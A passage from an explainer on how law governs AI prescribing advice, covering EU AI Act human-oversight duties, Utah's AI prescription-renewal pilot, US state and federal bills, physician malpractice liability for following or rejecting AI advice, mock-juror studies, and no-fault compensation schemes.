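Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system, particularly when it makes recommendations. Under Article 26, hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training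 and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, not a doctor's approval of every recommendation. Knowing that software can be wrong did little to protect the students in Lyell's experiment, so a developer who took the article seriously would test whether clinicians reject errors planted in its software's recommendations.

Medical software is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if an independent body must assess it before sale. EU device law usually requires this assessment for software that informs treatment decisions. The Boston model or a language model sold for choosing blood pressure drugs would therefore normally be high-risk, even if the FDA exempted it.

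The EU has postponed these duties, so they are not yet in force. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

The EU's older General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing, with exceptions that include explicit consent. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) cites official guidance that applies this right to decisions about access to health services. The guidance says human involvement must be meaningful, so the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A doctor who approved a beta blocker without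 opening the patient's record would not meet that standard.

### Prescribing without a doctor's approval

Utah has gone further than most places in letting software act alone. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI questions patients and renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The program covers about 190 common drugs and excludes pain medication, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and injections, which would not rule out a beta blocker tablet. The software cannot prescribe a new drug, so it could not make the original mistake in the invented case, but it might renew that prescription.

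Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software handles that class alone. This check can detect common errors but not rare ones. If 1% of renewals were wrong, reviewers would still have an 8% chance of finding no errors among 250. Even if they found none, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.2%. The reviewers would also have to ask whether the patient ever needed the drug, since a renewal for an unnecessary beta blocker can look ordinary.

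Doctronic reported that its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That figure measures agreement on a different task, not how often renewals are safe. Utah can waive its own rules for the pilot but not federal ones, and under FDA guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients is a device.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), a federal bill, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorized the system and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. If both conditions were met, software could start the invented patient on a beta blocker without a clinician's decision.

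Other states have moved in the opposite direction. Texas S.B. 1188, which took effect in September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations, but they must review the records the AI creates and tell patients they are using it. Illinois forbids therapists from letting AI produce treatment plans unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them. That law covers mental health therapy and would not apply to a recommendation for a blood pressure drug.

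California's A.B. 3030 gives clinics an incentive to review AI-generated messages to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. This exception is useful if providers review messages carefully, but omitting the disclaimer after a two-second review misleads patients. None of these three laws specifies how many errors a reviewer should catch.

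### Who is liable when advice is wrong

If a patient sues over a drug, an American court normally asks whether the clinician met the standard of care, meaning what a competent clinician would have done in the circumstances. Price, Gerke and Cohen applied this rule to AI in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), considering whether the AI's advice matched standard care, whether it was right and whether the doctor followed it.

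| The software's advice | Doctor accepts it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and right | Good outcome, no liability | Injury, liability |
| Standard but wrong | Injury, no liability | Good outcome, no liability |
| Non-standard but right | Good outcome, no liability | Injury, no liability |
| Non-standard and wrong | Injury, liability | Good outcome, no liability |

In both cases where the doctor is liable, the doctor departed from standard care and the patient was injured. Suppose software makes 100 non-standard suggestions and 90 are right. A doctor who accepts them all helps 90 patients but can face claims from the other 10, while one who rejects them all denies 90 patients a better treatment but faces no liability. Rejecting everything would still be legally safer even if 99 were right.

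Price, Gerke and Cohen conclude that the law encourages doctors to use AI to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. This incentive protects patients from needless beta blockers, but in the 1970s it would have discouraged doctors from giving the drugs to patients with heart failure who could have benefited. They expect the standard of care to change as AI becomes more common, so that ignoring a good program could eventually count as negligence.

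Adding a beta blocker for the invented patient is non-standard under the American guideline, so a doctor who accepts the suggestion takes on the legal risk. The software's advice would be a weak defense, because any exemption the program has from device regulation is on the understanding that the doctor does not primarily rely on it.

The doctor would still have a defense. Courts treat guidelines only as evidence of the standard of care, and many American doctors still start patients on beta blockers without a compelling indication. In England, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the treatment and the reasoning behind that opinion is logical. The European Society of Hypertension's guideline would help the doctor show such support. A doctor who followed a much more unusual drug recommendation would not have it.

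The patient must also prove that the drug caused the injury, usually by showing that this is more likely than not. In the LIFE trial, the rate of stroke was 25% lower on losartan than on atenolol. If the invented patient had a stroke on atenolol, the chance that losartan would have prevented it is therefore only about one in four. That chance would pass 50% only if atenolol more than doubled the risk of stroke compared with losartan. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome, but elsewhere this claim would probably fail.

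An asthma attack soon after a first dose of propranolol would be much easier to connect to the drug than a stroke would be. The law therefore puts more pressure on doctors to check for asthma than to ask whether a beta blocker is the best choice. A program that caused a few extra strokes across thousands of patients could do more harm than the asthma attacks but lead to fewer successful claims.

### What mock jurors decided

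Ordinary people sometimes judge doctors differently than this analysis predicts. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to read one of four versions of a case. In all four, a doctor received advice from an AI system and the patient came to harm, but the versions differed in whether the advice was standard or non-standard and whether the doctor accepted it.

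Participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it, as the analysis predicts. But they did not show similar leniency toward doctors who rejected non-standard advice and gave standard care. They seem to have cared both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor followed the software's advice. If they are typical, refusing the beta blocker may give a doctor less legal protection than the table suggests.

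A 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in *NEJM AI* also found that disagreeing with software can count against a doctor. Participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it. The comparison with prescribing is imperfect because a missed bleed is plainly an error, while refusing an unusual drug may be good practice.

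Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts from each side, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case together. A judge can also dismiss a claim before it reaches a jury if no expert will testify that the doctor departed from the standard of care.

Courts have decided too few cases to settle who is liable for harm. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, examined 51 American cases in which people blamed software for physical injuries, and they had to include software that was not AI. These cases offer little guidance about a doctor who accepts an unusual drug recommendation from a modern language model.

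### Compensation without proof of fault

A patient may not know whom to sue. Holm and colleagues explain that an English patient could sue the hospital trust, either as the doctor's employer or for failing to provide a safe system of care, or sue the software's developer. They describe a program that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had routinely sent those patients to intensive care, where treatment improved their survival, so the training data made them appear to be at lower risk. To sue over such advice, a patient would need to discover a flaw in the training data that the doctor could not see.

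New EU rules will make some claims against developers easier. They treat software as a product and apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Courts will be able to presume a defect, or its link to the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Gitau notes that the AI Act does not settle who is responsible.

Holm and colleagues argue for compensating patients without asking who was at fault. They imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain, as the department's guideline requires. The doctor has been told the system is more accurate than the average cardiologist. It gives one diagnosis a 76% probability, and she starts the recommended treatment. But the patient has a rarer condition that makes the treatment dangerous.

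Under the usual principles, the doctor is negligent if an emergency specialist would have made the right decision. But the hospital told her to trust the system and gave her little time to question it. Holm and colleagues compare overruling the system to overruling a senior colleague on the telephone. They accept that a doctor who follows obviously bad advice can be negligent, but think that conscientious doctors will predictably follow some bad advice too. The experiments on automation bias support this last claim.

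New Zealand has had a no-fault scheme since 1974. Injured patients cannot sue for damages, but they can claim for a treatment injury, meaning one that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, given the patient's underlying condition. The public body that runs the scheme gathers the evidence, and patients can appeal against the decision. General taxation and a levy on people in work fund the scheme. From 1992 patients had to show a medical error, until the government dropped that requirement in 2005. The reforms gave more people access to compensation and raised the cost.

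Cost is the most common reason other countries don't adopt no-fault schemes. Critics also say that doctors and hospitals will take less care if nobody blames them. Holm and colleagues write that supporters expect doctors and hospitals to report mistakes more readily when nobody has to prove fault. Such reports would be especially useful for software, because its errors repeat. But a developer who pays nothing for injuries has less reason to fix the program, so a scheme could charge developers according to the claims their products cause.

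How much no-fault compensation would help the patient on a needless beta blocker would depend on the injury. After a severe asthma attack, the patient would not have to prove that the doctor should have caught the software's mistake. Compensation for a stroke would still be hard to get, because high blood pressure also causes strokes and the scheme takes the underlying condition into account. If the drug only made the patient tired, the scheme might pay nothing, because fatigue is an ordinary consequence of the drug.
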